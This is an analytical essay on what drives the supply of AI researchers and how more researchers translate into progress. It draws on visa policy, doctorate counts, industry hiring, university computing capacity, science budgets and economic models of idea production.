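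Doran, Gelber and Isen studied visa lotteries, which come closer to an experiment. In 2006 and 2007, companies that applied on the day the visas ran out got them by chance. Bound and colleagues report that winning had no effect on a company's later patents or total employment. The losing companies probably hired someone else just as good. This shows that one visa matters little to one company, but it is weaker evidence about the national total, because those other hires had to come from somewhere.

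The effect of the visas on AI worldwide depends on whether they led more people to train. India awarded 176,000 first degrees in science and engineering in 1990 and 455,000 in 2000. The hope of an American job may have encouraged some of these students, and those who didn't get a visa, or who later went home, could still work in computing in India. Tech Wire Asia's *India and US benefit from panned H-1B work visa program* summarises a study in which Khanna and Morales found that the average worker in both countries gained from the programme. The United States' gain is therefore unlikely to have been simply India's loss, though higher incomes don't necessarily mean more researchers.

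### The industry and research want the same people

The last step is the weakest, because a boom that increases the number of people who could do research also raises what they can earn elsewhere. A graduate who could earn $90,000 a year as a programmer or $30,000 as a doctoral student gives up $300,000 in pay over a five-year doctorate. If programmers' pay rises by 18 per cent, as it did in the 1990s, and the student's income stays the same, the lost pay rises by 27 per cent, to about $381,000.

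The number of doctorates changed as this would suggest. By federal counts, American universities awarded about 880 doctorates in computer science in 1995 and only about 750 in 2002, even though bachelor's degrees had roughly doubled. Doctorates then more than doubled, to about 1,700 in 2008, while bachelor's degrees were falling. Most people who finished in 2002 had started in the middle of the boom, when companies were desperate for programmers. Those who finished in 2008 had mostly started just after the bust, when there were many more graduates and fewer good jobs.

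Changes in research grants and in the number of foreign students could explain part of this. But if the apparent pattern is real, the internet boom of 1995 did lead to more computing researchers, but only after the bust freed people to go into research. The increase was therefore visible in 2008 but not in 2002.

The industry also employs researchers, but it hired programmers much faster than it expanded research. Computing companies' share of private American research spending rose from 19.5 per cent in 1991 to 22.1 per cent in 1998. Over the 1990s, computer scientists' share of the graduate workforce rose from 3.3 to 5.7 per cent.

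Very few computer science graduates get a doctorate in AI. The Computing Research Association's survey for 2024–25 covers an estimated 600 AI doctorates. If AI had the same share of students from abroad as computer science as a whole, about 220 of those doctorates went to Americans. Many of these Americans probably finished their first degrees around 2018, when American universities awarded about 80,000 bachelor's degrees in computer science, which works out to fewer than 3 AI doctorates per 1,000 graduates.

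At this rate, a repeat of the internet boom, with 34,000 additional graduates a year at its peak, would produce fewer than 100 additional AI doctorates a year. Many AI researchers have no doctorate. If 42 per cent of the additional researchers have one, as on the American part of the Stanford HAI list, the boom would add a little over 200 researchers a year, or about 0.1 per cent of that list. The real number could be higher, because the boom also draws in people with degrees in mathematics or physics. It could also be lower, because students who choose computing for the money are probably less interested than average in a doctorate, which means five years of low pay.

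### Young programmers in 2026

AI may now be weakening the second step as well. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Programming is one such job, because AI systems now write a good deal of code.

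The cause of the gap is less clear. Companies may be using AI for the simple tasks they used to give beginners. But technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and a company that wants to shrink without dismissing people stops hiring beginners first. If interest rates and earlier over-hiring are to blame, the jobs should return in the next upswing, as they did after 2001. If AI is to blame, the IT industry could keep growing without hiring many new graduates, and students would have less reason to choose computer science.

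A poor job market should make research more attractive, as it seems to have done after 2001. Applications to computing doctorates have risen, but the number of new doctoral students has fallen. The research system had room in 2002 for people the industry didn't hire, but it seems to have less now.

### The $100,000 visa fee

Since foreign students earn most American doctorates in computer science, visa rules probably affect the supply of AI researchers more than American teenagers' choice of degree does. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. He argued that companies were using the visa to hold down pay, which made it harder for American science and engineering graduates to find work. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026), a second proclamation, extended the payment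 requirement to September 2027.

The government can't currently enforce the $100,000 H-1B fee. According to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026), a federal court in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025. A court in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, ruling that the president's power to keep foreigners out doesn't include a power to tax. On 30 September, a judge in California also blocked it, including under the extension. The government has appealed both rulings against it. In October, Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* (2026) cited an immigration law firm whose clients had begun to get approvals without paying.

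The payment would raise the cost of hiring an ordinary programmer by a much larger proportion than the cost of hiring a leading AI researcher. Spread over the six years a visa can last, it is about $16,700 a year. That is 28 per cent of the pay of a programmer who earns $60,000, but less than 3 per cent for a researcher who earns $600,000. A postdoc's pay is closer to the programmer's, so the payment would be a bigger obstacle for a university recruiting a postdoc from abroad than for OpenAI recruiting a leading researcher.

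Employers had paid the $100,000 H-1B visa fee for just over 700 petitions by September 2026, as Caldwell (2026) reports in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*. At the same time, the government replaced the random visa lottery with one that favours higher-paid workers. Registrations fell by nearly 40 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). White House figures in Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (2026) show that the largest staffing and outsourcing companies cut their registrations from 24,946 to 2,055, and that the share of registrants with at least an American master's degree rose from 45 to 66 per cent.

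If the overall fall was 40 per cent, those shares imply that registrants with an American master's degree or more fell by about 12 per cent and everyone else by about 63 per cent. Probably few of the missing registrants would have become AI researchers. The changes have therefore probably harmed AI research much less than the headline figures suggest, although even a 12 per cent fall would matter if it lasted.

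A separate proposal could do more damage. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a fee of $103,265 for every new visa that counts towards the annual limit, now about 85,000. Unlike the payment of 2025, this fee would apply to foreign students who are already in the United States and want to take a job there. Universities and non-profit research institutes have been exempt from the limit since 2000, so they would presumably not pay. The proposal could make it easier for foreign graduates with new AI doctorates to get a university post than a job at a small company, while the largest companies could easily afford the fee. It could also discourage foreign students from coming to study, which would leave American universities with fewer doctoral students.

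### When the industry buys machines instead

In the 1990s, a growing software company mostly needed more people. The largest technology companies now spend much of their additional money on chips and data centres, so the industry can grow enormously without hiring in proportion.

Suppose an industry spends $100 billion a year, half on staff and half on machines. It then doubles its spending but puts most of the increase into machines, so spending on staff rises by 20 per cent to $60 billion, while spending on machines rises to $140 billion. With a wage elasticity of 2, close to the estimate for computer scientists, the number of staff rises by about 13 per cent and their pay by about 6 per cent. If the industry had kept splitting its spending equally, the number of staff would have risen by 59 per cent.

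The mechanism still works in this example, but the elasticity of staff numbers with respect to industry size has dropped from 0.67 to less than 0.2. It would drop further if AI tools took over beginners' work. A forecast that used the 1990s relationship between growth in the industry's spending and the number of researchers would now be far too high.

Spending on machines can also raise demand for the few people who can make those machines more productive, which probably explains part of the gap between the pay of leading AI researchers and the prospects of young programmers. Students and experienced engineers can see that gap, and many will try to move into AI even if the rest of the industry stops hiring. As in the 1990s, most of the first to arrive will already have technical jobs, and some will leave other research.

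## What universities add to AI research, and what they lose to companies

Universities supply AI research with trained people and published ideas. Companies use both, but hiring a professor takes that person away from the university, while using a published method leaves it available to everyone else.

When Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote about well-funded universities in 2012, a university could still build the best AI system of its kind. That year Alex Krizhevsky, a doctoral student in Toronto, used two graphics cards made for video games to train AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. In 2013 his supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, sold their small company to Google and moved there with two of his students. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary of economic research on AI scientists' careers, describes the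 sale as the start of a wider move from universities to large technology companies.

### Where today's methods came from

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of a huge number of connections. The table lists some of the methods used to build them.

| Method | What it does | Year | Where researchers developed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Works out how to adjust each connection | 1986 | University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon |
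| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of a network for each input | 1991 | MIT and Toronto |
| Attention | Lets a network pick out the relevant parts of a text | 2014 | Montreal and Jacobs University Bremen |
| Adam | Sets the size of each adjustment | 2014 | Amsterdam and Toronto |
| Residual connections | Make very deep networks trainable | 2015 | Microsoft |
| Transformer | Builds a whole language model around attention | 2017 | Google |
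| Learning from human preferences | Trains a model on people's choices between its outputs | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Scaling laws | Predict how much a larger model will improve | 2020 | OpenAI |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster by moving less data around the chip | 2022 | Stanford and Buffalo |

The older methods mostly came from universities and the newer ones mostly from companies. FlashAttention is an exception, and it shows that a small academic group can still invent something that leading companies want. The list includes only selected successes, so the split of five to four means little.

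It is also hard to give either universities or companies all the credit. Google's Transformer built on the attention method from Montreal, and most of the Transformer's inventors had trained at universities. But companies might have discovered some academic methods on their own. In the late 1980s, for example, Bell Labs, the research arm of an American telephone company, developed much of the technology that AlexNet later used.

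The case for universities is strongest where an idea has little commercial appeal. Few companies wanted neural networks in the early 2000s. In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research charity that gets much of its money from governments, began to support a small group of scientists around Hinton who still worked on them. It seems unlikely that a company would have paid for this work at the time. But such ideas can take a long time to matter. Mixture of experts, for example, was about 30 years old before it became common in large language models.

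### Most of the papers, hardly any of the leading models

Universities now build almost none of the most notable models. Of the 95 models from 2025 on Epoch AI's list, one came from academia alone and five from collaborations between universities and companies, according to Stanford HAI. From 2014 to 2025 Google produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities, produced 26 each.

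But academia leads companies in publications. It produced 68 per cent of AI papers in 2024. Companies accounted for 19 of the hundred most-cited papers of 2022 but only six in 2024, so academia's lead in highly cited papers also seems to be growing. These counts leave out collaborations between companies and other institutions. Google took part in seven of the hundred most-cited papers of 2024, as many as Stanford.

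Companies have become more secretive, and nobody can cite methods they don't disclose. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. Universities' share of *published* ideas can therefore rise while their share of all ideas falls, so a rise doesn't show that companies now have fewer good ideas.

Secrecy may also make university research more useful to companies. If OpenAI and Google stop sharing their findings with each other, university papers become one of the few sources of new methods that both can use. But academics also stop hearing about the problems that arise in the largest models, so they may spend years on questions that companies have already answered.

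### Where new doctorates go

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in the journal Science that industry was taking over basic AI research. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were in fact being "priced out". The paper's evidence included the share of new AI PhD graduates from North American universities who went to industry, which rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent by 2020.

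The annual figures in Stanford HAI's education chapter, which come from the Computing Research Association's survey, show how this happened.

| Year | New AI doctorates who went to industry | To academia | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 67% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The shares are of new AI PhDs who went to industry, academia or government. Between 2010 and 2022, the number who went to industry each year rose by 204, and the number who stayed in academia rose by seven. Companies took nearly all of the growth in AI doctorates, so the academic share fell even though universities kept about as many new PhDs each year as before.

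The pattern changed between 2022 and 2024, when the yearly total grew by 80 people and academia accounted for 66 of the increase. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. That may be too optimistic, because some academic jobs are temporary. A person who takes a postdoc in 2024 and joins a company in 2026 still counts as having gone to academia.

The latest figures also suggest that the change was temporary. Among new American PhD graduates in all areas of computing, not just AI, the share who went to industry fell from 63 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2024, then rose to 61 per cent in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. The share who went to academia fell from 40 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025.

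These percentages leave out many people. In 2025 the departments did not know where 578 of their 2,093 new doctoral graduates had gone. Industry's share of all the graduates could have been anywhere from 45 per cent, if none of those 578 went there, to 72 per cent, if all of them did. Some departments are also missing from the survey altogether. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), its average response rate has been 73 per cent, compared with over 90 per cent for the federal survey of people who earn doctorates.

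A much broader definition of AI gives a similar split. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) counts 4,854 new AI-relevant American doctorates in mathematics and computer science in 2022, about 13 times the table's figure for that year. In 2023, 70 per cent of such graduates went to the private sector. Their number had grown by only about 20 per cent since 2014, while the number in the narrower group more than doubled. Some of the narrower group's growth may therefore come from students in neighbouring subjects choosing AI topics.

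### Researchers who leave universities later

Established academics, as well as new PhDs, can leave for companies. A study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute linked publications to US Census Bureau employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Industry employed 48 per cent of them in 2001, long before AlexNet, and 68 per cent in 2019.

Pay is an obvious reason to leave universities for companies. In 2015 dollars, the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned at least $595,000 in 2001 and at least $1.94 million by the end of the period. The equivalent academic figure rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the industry figure went from about twice the academic one to about five times. Average academic pay fell after inflation.

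Most of the people who moved were young, and most joined large, old companies. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of publication records, also found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. If, as seems likely, a small part of the field does much of the best work, losing these researchers matters more than losing the same number of typical ones.

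After moving permanently to companies, researchers published 65 per cent fewer papers a year than similar people who changed jobs within academia. They also filed 530 per cent more patents, but from a very low base, and their chance of filing any in a given year rose by only six percentage points. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that the papers they still write tend to be less novel and have less impact.

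Researchers who move to companies may do as much research as before, even if their published papers look worse, because a company may forbid them to publish their best results. Moving a good researcher from a university with a few hundred chips to a company with a hundred thousand could easily speed up progress in leading models, at least at first, but people outside the company can't learn from the results it doesn't publish.

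It is now fairly rare for professors to leave for companies. In 2025, 90 per cent of the computing departments that answered the question in the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* had lost at least one member of faculty, but only 7.5 per cent of the losses were to industry. Retirement accounted for 39 per cent and moves to other universities for 38 per cent. If the 109 departments lost two or three people each, roughly 16 to 25 people went to industry. That is around half a per cent a year of the about 4,200 tenure-track professors of computing (those with permanent posts or a path to one) in North American departments. The proportion could well be higher in AI, and it leaves out professors who take a part-time job at a company and keep their university post.

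Universities seem to lose more people before hiring them than after. They filled 78 per cent of the assistant professorships they advertised in 2025 and 57 per cent of the associate professorships. Of the departments with unfilled posts, 46 per cent gave rejected offers as the main reason, and only 21 per cent a lack of qualified candidates. Some of the people who rejected offers will have chosen another university, so not every rejection is a loss to academia.

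### What happens to the students

A professor who leaves for a company also stops training students. The typical computing department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor. If the university never fills the post, the loss starts about five years later, because students who are close to finishing probably graduate anyway. Ten years after the move, the university has awarded about two fewer doctorates than it otherwise would have. If it finds an equally good replacement after a year, the loss is less than half a doctorate.

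Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, compared the start-ups of students at universities that lost many AI professors between 2004 and 2018 with those of students at universities that lost few. Students at the universities that lost more professors founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the professors had tenure, worked at top universities or specialised in deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

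Gofman and Jin think students learned less about AI after professors left, and so were less able to start an AI company. Something else might have caused both the departures and the shortage of start-ups. A university in decline could lose professors and good students at the same time. In a city with a booming technology industry, companies might hire the professors as well as the students who would otherwise have founded companies. Gofman and Jin tested for such shocks to a city or a university and found them an unlikely explanation.

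The timing supports them, since Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* reports that the effect was strongest among students who enrolled after the professor had left. It was also larger for doctoral students, who depend most on their supervisor, than for undergraduates.

The timing also fits another explanation. After a well-known professor leaves, ambitious students may choose a different university and found their companies there, so the first university has fewer start-ups but the country may have just as many. A comparison between universities can't easily show whether talent was lost or just went elsewhere. Start-ups are also an indirect measure of research, because an AI company can succeed with methods that other people invented. The study is good evidence that professors matter to their students, but much weaker evidence that professors' departures slow AI progress.

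The supply of doctorates depends more on the total number of professors than on where departing professors go. In the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks from year to year, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6 per cent in 2025, associate professors by 1.1 per cent and full professors by 5.4 per cent. If the overall fall was 4 per cent and applied to all 4,200 professors, universities would eventually award about 75 fewer doctorates a year, out of roughly 2,200.

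The fall may not last, since departments expect to hire 11.5 per cent more assistant professors next year. It is also specific to computing. Higher Ed Dive reports that the number of tenure-track faculty across all subjects grew by 7 per cent in 2025. Competition from companies and falling computer science enrolment are possible reasons for the difference.

### The gap in computing power

Universities have far fewer chips than companies. The usual unit for comparison is the H100, a processor for AI that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the same training would take one H100 about 580,000 days. Dividing that figure by the number of chips in a cluster gives the number of days the cluster would need.

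| Computer | H100s or similar chips | Time to train a model like GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Marlowe, at Stanford | 248 | 6.4 years |
| Princeton's cluster for AI research | 300 | 5.3 years |
| Isambard-AI, Britain's national AI computer | 5,448 | 15 weeks |
| JUPITER, Europe's largest research computer | about 24,000 | 24 days |
| A company cluster | 100,000 | 6 days |

The table overstates the computing power a research group can get from the public machines, because hundreds of groups share them and none can use a whole machine for weeks at a time. GPT-4 is also an old model. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 25 times as much computing power, and one of them would take Marlowe 160 years.

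The gap tends to widen by itself. The world's AI computing capacity equalled 17.1 million H100s in Stanford HAI's latest count and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a university that buys a cluster and doesn't expand it loses about 70 per cent of its share of the world's capacity within a year. Isambard-AI amounts to about 0.03 per cent of the total. Britain plans to increase its public AI computing capacity 20-fold by 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year over five years, so its share would still shrink if the world kept up its recent pace.

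Much academic research doesn't need a company's budget. FlashAttention came from people who understood how a chip moves data, and they could demonstrate it on a small number of chips. Academics can also study the models that companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download. But a researcher who wants to test whether a new training method works at the largest scale has to persuade a company to try it, or join one. The shortage of chips is therefore another reason for good researchers to leave universities, and higher salaries can't remove it.

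### What public programmes have bought

Governments have responded by buying computers for academics, paying for training, and recruiting researchers from abroad. Of these, only training reliably increases the number of AI researchers worldwide.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American attempt to narrow the computing gap. In 2023 an official task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) instead began with a pilot in January 2024, which relied on existing public computers and donations from companies. Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and other support, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. By mid-2025 the pilot had helped more than 400 research teams.

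Almost all of those teams already existed, so the pilot did more to expand what teams could do than to create new ones. It may have kept a few people in academia who would otherwise have left for companies, but nobody seems to have measured this. The donations also benefit the donors commercially, because a student who learns on Nvidia's chips or Microsoft's cloud is likely to want them later.

Britain has been less steady. Its government planned an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, cancelled it in August 2024 after an election, and revived it in June 2025 with £750 million. Isambard-AI, which cost about £225 million, opened in Bristol in July 2025. Canada promised C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024, some of it for companies. The European Union has chosen 19 "AI factories", public computing centres that have support staff and serve small companies as well as academics. These programmes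 all help existing researchers.

Training programmes have a clearer effect on the number of researchers. From 2019 Britain paid about £100 million for 16 centres that were to train 1,000 doctoral students in AI, or £100,000 per student. In 2023 it announced another 12 centres, for £117 million. Some of the students would have taken a doctorate anyway, in AI or another subject. If half of the 1,000 would have become AI researchers without the programme, each additional researcher cost £200,000, which is still cheap compared with what companies pay an experienced researcher for a year.

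The NSF's AI institutes combine training with research. By 2023 there were 25 of them, each with up to about $20 million over five years, or up to about $100 million a year in total. If half the money goes to students, and a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year including fees and overheads, the institutes support about 500 students at a time and might produce 100 doctorates a year. Professors who already worked on AI lead the institutes, and they would probably have funded some of these students through other grants. Many of the institutes apply AI to subjects such as farming, weather and education, so their graduates may do little to advance the leading models.

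Recruiting researchers from abroad gets results much faster. In 2025 Britain set up a £54 million Global Talent Fund to bring in 60 to 80 researchers, including members of their teams. That works out at £675,000 to £900,000 per person, about seven to nine times the cost of a doctoral place, although the fund also covers research costs. The European Union's "Choose Europe" offers €500 million for 2025 to 2027, and Canada has announced C$1.7 billion to attract more than 1,000 researchers and students. All three programmes cover many subjects besides AI.

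Like work visas, these programmes mostly move existing researchers between countries, and a scientist who leaves Boston for Bristol might have less computing power there. They do increase the total number of researchers when they recruit people who would otherwise have left research, and there may be more such people than usual while American grants are uncertain.

China recruits scientists from abroad and builds up its own universities on a larger scale. Its Thousand Talents programme, which began in 2008, brought in thousands of scientists, many of them Chinese citizens who had trained in the United States. In 2019 the education ministry allowed the first 35 universities to open undergraduate degrees in AI, and within about five years more than 500 offered them. Some of these degrees are probably computer science under a new name, so the increase in specialists is smaller than the number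 of degrees suggests.

Still, China's domestic training is clearly good enough to produce researchers for leading AI companies. More than half of the researchers behind the main papers of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivalled the best American ones in early 2025, had studied and worked only in China. Unlike scientists who return from abroad, they add to the total number of researchers. This is probably the best recent support for the 2012 claim that a country's growing wealth can produce more AI researchers by improving its universities.

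### American science budgets in 2026

While other governments were trying to attract American researchers, the Trump administration proposed to fund far fewer of them. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 would have cut the NSF by 57 per cent, from about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion, and the NIH by about 40 per cent.

Congress rejected the proposed cuts. In early 2026 it gave the NSF $8.75 billion, a little over 3 per cent less than before, not counting inflation, and slightly increased the NIH's budget. A forecaster would have expected a collapse in academic research based on the proposal, but almost no change based on the final budget alone.

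Universities fared worse than the final budget suggests. In 2025 the NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants, many for science education or diversity work, though courts later restored some. It first offered 1,000 graduate fellowships that year, half the usual number, and then added 500. It also lost many of the people who choose and manage its grants. According to *10,000 scientists gone* (2026), the Genetic Literacy Project's reprint of an analysis by Science, the NSF had 517 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics before Trump took office. By the end of November 2025 it had 205 fewer, a drop of 40 per cent. Formal redundancies explain only a small part of the losses across the agencies in the analysis.

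A change in how agencies pay grants can also reduce research without a budget cut. Agencies have usually paid many multi-year grants one year at a time. In 2025 the administration pressed them to pay more grants in full at the start. Suppose an agency has $500 million a year and gives five-year grants worth $100,000 a year. If it pays annually, it can support 5,000 projects at once and start 1,000 new ones each year. If it switches to paying every new grant in full at the start, it still owes $400 million to older projects in the first year. The remaining $100 million pays for only 200 new projects at $500,000 each.

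| Year | New projects | Projects under way |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 4,200 |
| 2 | 400 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 600 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 800 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

In this example, the number of projects falls by 40 per cent and takes nine years to recover, even though the budget never changes. The real change was only partial, so its effect should be smaller. Scientists who already have a grant keep their funding in the example, so the loss falls on those who need a new one, as it did after the NIH doubling.

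A threatened budget cut can plausibly reduce the number of researchers almost as much as a real one, because a university that promises a student five years of support has to guess at future budgets. Departments decide in the spring how many doctoral students to admit for the autumn. In spring 2025 they faced a possible cut of more than half to the NSF's budget, and they didn't learn until the following winter that Congress had rejected it. This may partly explain why fewer doctoral students started in 2025, although visa problems may also have contributed. The Computing Research Association expects the smaller intake to lead to fewer doctorates in the early 2030s.

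The administration regards AI as a priority, and its proposal for the NSF would have kept spending on AI roughly level while cutting it for most other subjects. But many AI researchers trained in physics, mathematics or statistics, so cuts to those subjects would still reduce the number of people who could later switch to AI. In the short run, the cuts could instead lead more people to switch, since a physicist who can't get a grant has more reason to apply to an AI company.

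### How much the leading models still depend on universities

One view is that universities no longer affect how fast the leading models improve. Companies have the chips, the data and most of the researchers, and they build nearly all the notable models. They also learn things from their largest training runs that no academic can find out. Closing every university AI laboratory tomorrow would probably make little difference to the quality of next year's models.

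Supporters of universities can accept all this and reply that a year is too short a time to judge by. Companies hire people trained at universities, but today's smaller intake of doctoral students will hardly affect companies before 2030.

How much companies would then suffer depends on how much they need people with doctorates in AI specifically, and they seem to need them less than one might think. Suppose the leading companies together employ 5,000 researchers, want 50 per cent more next year and lose 5 per cent to other work. They would need 2,750 new people. In 2024 the survey traced 288 people with new North American AI doctorates to jobs in all of industry, about a tenth of that number. The companies would have to find the rest among experienced researchers, engineers, graduates from other countries and people with doctorates in other subjects. Some companies train newcomers themselves.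 OpenAI, for instance, has run a six-month paid programme for people from other fields.

The leading companies could probably manage for some time with fewer AI doctorates, but they would find it much harder to do without universities in general, because nearly all of their other recruits studied at one. No company teaches mathematics and programming to 18-year-olds on a large scale. The wider science budget therefore matters more to AI than any one AI programme does.

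It is harder to judge how much companies depend on academic ideas. Stanford HAI's count of highly cited papers shows that universities still produce work other researchers find useful, but it doesn't measure how much of that work ends up in leading models. FlashAttention and several techniques for running models cheaply did. Most of the largest recent changes, including training models to reason at length before they answer, seem to have come from companies. A reasonable guess is that academic ideas now make the leading models somewhat cheaper and better, and that without them progress would be delayed, more likely by months than years. This guess could be badly wrong if the present approach stopped working, because companies would then need ideas they had no commercial reason to explore. Neural networks were once such an idea, and survived because university researchers kept working on them.

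For the 2012 argument, this means that better-funded universities still increase the number of people who can do AI research, but this affects leading models late and mostly through companies. If the recent pattern holds, someone who starts an AI doctorate now has roughly a two-in-three chance of going to work for a company, where their contribution will depend partly on how many chips they can use.

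## Whether more researchers produce proportionally more progress

Doubling the number of researchers in a field rarely doubles its rate of progress, because some of them duplicate one another's work and the remaining problems get harder. Duplication reduces the gain immediately, and harder problems reduce it further over years or decades.

### An equation for progress

Economists describe this link with an ideas production function, which gives the rate of technical progress from the number of researchers and the progress already made. Most forecasters of AI use a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

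growth rate of *A* = *c* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers, and *c* is a constant. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Paul Romer assumed this in an influential 1990 model.

A value of *λ* below 1 represents duplicated work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory can double its output by doing everything twice, but two teams that write the same paper add only one paper's worth of knowledge. If *λ* is 0.75, having 100 times as many researchers makes progress only about 32 times as fast.

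A value of *β* above 0 means that the remaining problems get harder. One reason is that the easy problems run out. Another is that newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, which economists call the burden of knowledge. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find* presents evidence that this burden is growing in AI research, but adds that more resources could make up for it.

### Doubling the researchers in the whole economy

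*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a *λ* of 0.75 and a *β* of 2.4 for the economy as a whole, where technology means productivity. With these values, if the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, productivity grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

Suppose the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then goes back to growing by 4 per cent a year. Productivity growth immediately rises by 68 per cent (a factor of 2^0.75). But the larger workforce gets through the easier problems sooner, so growth gradually returns to its old rate.

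| Years after the doubling | Growth rate | Technology compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10% | the same |
| 10 | 1.79% | 7% higher |
| 25 | 1.55% | 14% higher |
| 50 | 1.37% | 19% higher |
| 100 | 1.28% | 23% higher |
| Eventually | 1.25% | 24% higher |

The final gain is a factor of 2^(0.75/2.4), or 24 per cent. At the normal growth rate, the economy would have taken about 17 years to make that gain, which is also how long the number of researchers would have taken to double anyway at 4 per cent a year. The sudden doubling therefore brings very distant advances forward by about 17 years, and nearer ones by less. An advance 30 years away arrives about nine years early, and one ten years away arrives a little under four years early.

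In this model, more researchers advance technology, but they don't make progress accelerate indefinitely. Even steady progress requires a growing number of them. If that number stopped growing, the growth rate would halve in about 33 years.

Sustaining faster progress requires far more researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making progress ten times as fast for a decade would require research effort to rise 21.5-fold at the start, to offset duplicated work, and then grow by 40 per cent a year as the problems get harder. By the end, it would be about 600 times its original size. They have in mind research by AI systems, since the number of human researchers can't grow that fast.

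### The same doubling in AI software

For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought use a *λ* of 0.6 and a *β* of 0.25. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from additional computing power. It has doubled when the same computers can do as much useful work as two copies of the old system. Davidson and Houlden give researchers and computing power for experiments equal weight in research, so the exponent for researchers alone is half of *λ*, or 0.3.

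| Effect of doubling the number of researchers | Whole economy | AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rise in the growth rate | 68% | 23% |
| Eventual rise in the level of technology | 24% | 130% |
| Time normally needed for the same rise | 17 years | under 4 months |

The immediate effect is smaller for AI than for the whole economy because researchers are only part of the input and because Davidson and Houlden assume more duplication. The eventual effect is larger because *β* is only about a tenth as high. Each doubling of AI software makes the next improvement only slightly harder to find, while a doubling of economy-wide productivity makes further gains much harder.

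The bottom row of the table matters most for forecasting when AI will arrive. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI software has recently doubled every three months. A gain of 130 per cent is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the field forward by only 3.6 months. Other inputs, especially computing power, have been growing so quickly that their effect soon exceeds that of a single doubling of the number of researchers. If those inputs grew more slowly and software took a year to double, the same additional researchers would bring progress forward by more than a year.

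These figures are rough. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for the value of *λ*, and they consider an eventual effect anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 doublings plausible. They also chose the figures for a future in which AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, so the figures apply only approximately to human researchers today.

### Chips and crops

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which compared research effort with progress across industries, products and firms. It found that effort was rising substantially while progress per researcher fell sharply. Van Reenen also worked on the study of the NIH doubling, and Jones devised the equation above. *Science is getting harder* describes a similar trend in basic science, where the number of scientists and publications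 has grown substantially.

The most famous example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Returns to chip research were high, even though the research got harder. Over 45 years, the density of chips doubled about 22 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, so each doubling of researchers went with about five doublings of density. The industry could hire enough people to keep going, and the results were worth far more than the additional effort.

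Some economists also object to measuring progress by its growth rate. An OECD analysis gives the example of crop yields whose growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent a year while research effort stayed constant. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, ideas became harder to find in this case. But a yearly gain of 1.5 units is 1.5 per cent of a yield of 100 and 1.0 per cent of a yield of 150, so the same research effort still adds the same amount of food each year.

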